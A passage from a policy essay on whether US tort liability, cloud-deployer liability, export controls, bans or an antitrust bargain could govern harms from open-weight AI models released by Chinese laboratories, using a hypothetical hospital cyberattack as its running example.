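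The hospital would first need an American court with power over Z.ai. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court barred New Jersey's courts from hearing an injured worker's suit against a British manufacturer that had not directed its sales at the state. Z.ai could argue that someone who posts a file for the whole world has not directed it at any state, but it also sells Americans access to its models, which would weaken that argument. A foreign laboratory that only published weights would therefore have a better defence than one that also ran a service.

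The hospital might also never see Z.ai's test results, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission. An American judge could penalise Z.ai for withholding the results. If Z.ai ignored the case altogether, the judge could enter a default judgment against it.

The hospital would then have to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but Chinese courts can enforce a foreign judgment if the other country's courts would enforce a Chinese one. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in a dispute over a sale of shares. It relied on an earlier case in which American courts had enforced a Chinese judgment against a California manufacturer over a helicopter crash.

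Enforcement in China is therefore possible, but the Wuhan case involved less than $200,000 and no national interest. A Chinese court can refuse to enforce a judgment that harms the country's sovereignty, security or public interest, and it might well refuse to enforce a $10 billion award against a leading AI company on those grounds. Guidance from China's highest court also allows judges to reject damages far above the victim's actual loss. The tenfold damages that could deter an American releaser in the earlier example would probably be unenforceable against a Chinese one.

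Z.ai's Hong Kong listing helps a plaintiff only a little, because courts there would probably refuse to enforce an American judgment if Z.ai had no American office and stayed away from the trial. Alibaba is easier to reach because its shares also trade in New York and it operates data centres in the United States.

In the earlier example of a $10 billion attack, a $20 million precaution reduced the risk by 0.8 percentage points. If victims had a 1% chance of collecting from a foreign company that released its weights, the precaution would save the company only $800,000 in expected liability. American liability would therefore give the company no reason to take the precaution. It would also give the company almost no reason to switch from closed to open release, because the company would owe little in practice either way.

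### American companies that run Chinese models

Victims may have more success suing the companies that run these models. Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people therefore rent access, and the Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can sell it.

A cloud company that runs GLM-5.3 for its customers has much the same control over how the model is used as a closed developer has. If the hospital's attacker had used such a service, the hospital could argue that the cloud company failed to take reasonable care. The company would struggle to claim it had no warning about this family of models, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2's own safeguards allow help with building cyberattacks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes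 many AI restrictions, agrees that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. The AI LEAD Act would also let victims recover damages from some American deployers when they cannot reach the developer.

This would work well for accidents, because an American company that sells a medicines app built on Qwen is easy to sue. Liability for cloud companies would also make careless use of dangerous open-weight models more expensive, reducing their price advantage over closed models.

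A determined attacker could still rent the model from a service outside the United States or run a weaker compressed copy at home. If American cloud companies became much stricter than foreign ones, some legitimate customers would leave too. Liability would then have pushed them from American deployers to foreign ones, rather than from closed models to open ones.

### Bans and export controls

In July 2026 Uren thought the Trump administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying listed organisations. But the list mainly restricts what Americans send to those companies and does not stop Americans from downloading published weights. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has published several leading models since then.

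A ban on using Chinese models would go further, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated one and decided against it. Banks and cloud companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, might comply with a ban, but it would hardly deter the hospital's attacker, who is already committing a crime. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but objects that the industry's campaign against one went too far. It argues that open models still pose foreseeable risks, which their developers should have to reduce as closed developers would. Distinguishing a ban from a duty to reduce risks is sensible, but the duty would still have to be enforced in China.

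Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Advanced chips and large cloud services are plausible chokepoints, because a laboratory needs them to train a frontier model and many users need them to run one. However, Webster's account suggests that chip controls have a side effect, because the resulting shortage is one reason Chinese laboratories let others run their models.

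American export law may encourage open release, because it generally does not restrict information that is already published. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. A company could have avoided needing a licence by publishing its weights. The government dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had survived, the exemption would have been a more direct legal reason to publish than anything tort law offers.

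### The argument that restriction causes displacement

Several writers warn that restricting American models would only help Chinese ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones. A commentary in Lawfare also rejects the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals.

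Lambert's timeline gives this argument some support, since Chinese companies supplied nearly all the important open models as Meta withdrew. The Manhattan Institute also says that developers looking for a model to download increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. But no American liability judgment or ban on open weights caused Meta to withdraw. The episode shows that foreign releases can fill the gap when an American company withdraws, whatever its reason.

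The argument is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. If the United States stopped one of its laboratories from publishing a model that could break into a hospital's defended network, Chinese laboratories might take another six months to publish an equivalent. Hospitals could use that time to patch their systems, so the protection would be worth keeping even though it was temporary.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses how dependence on foreign suppliers affects countries' AI sovereignty. Nobody could switch off a copy that a government already runs on its own computers, but if the United States and China both restricted future releases, that government might have to wait a long time for a better model.

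### An antitrust exemption in exchange for open weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain to increase the supply of American open models. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. In return, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

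The bargain addresses the unpredictability of American open releases. A startup that builds on Ergo does not know whether Amazon will publish a successor. Regular releases would also give American cloud companies an alternative to Chinese models, made by a developer that victims could actually sue.

Under the exchange, the laboratories would receive permission to cooperate against distillation, but in return they would have to publish models that make distillation easier. They would therefore want to publish versions too weak for competitors to learn much from, and Congress would have to define "capable" strictly enough to prevent this. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model in time.

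An antitrust exemption would not protect the releaser from the hospital's negligence claim. A laboratory that expected such claims might decline the bargain, since the liability it would take on may outweigh the benefit of being allowed to cooperate with competitors. The independent evaluation would reduce that worry because it would be good evidence of reasonable care, provided the evaluators had tested the model with its refusals removed.
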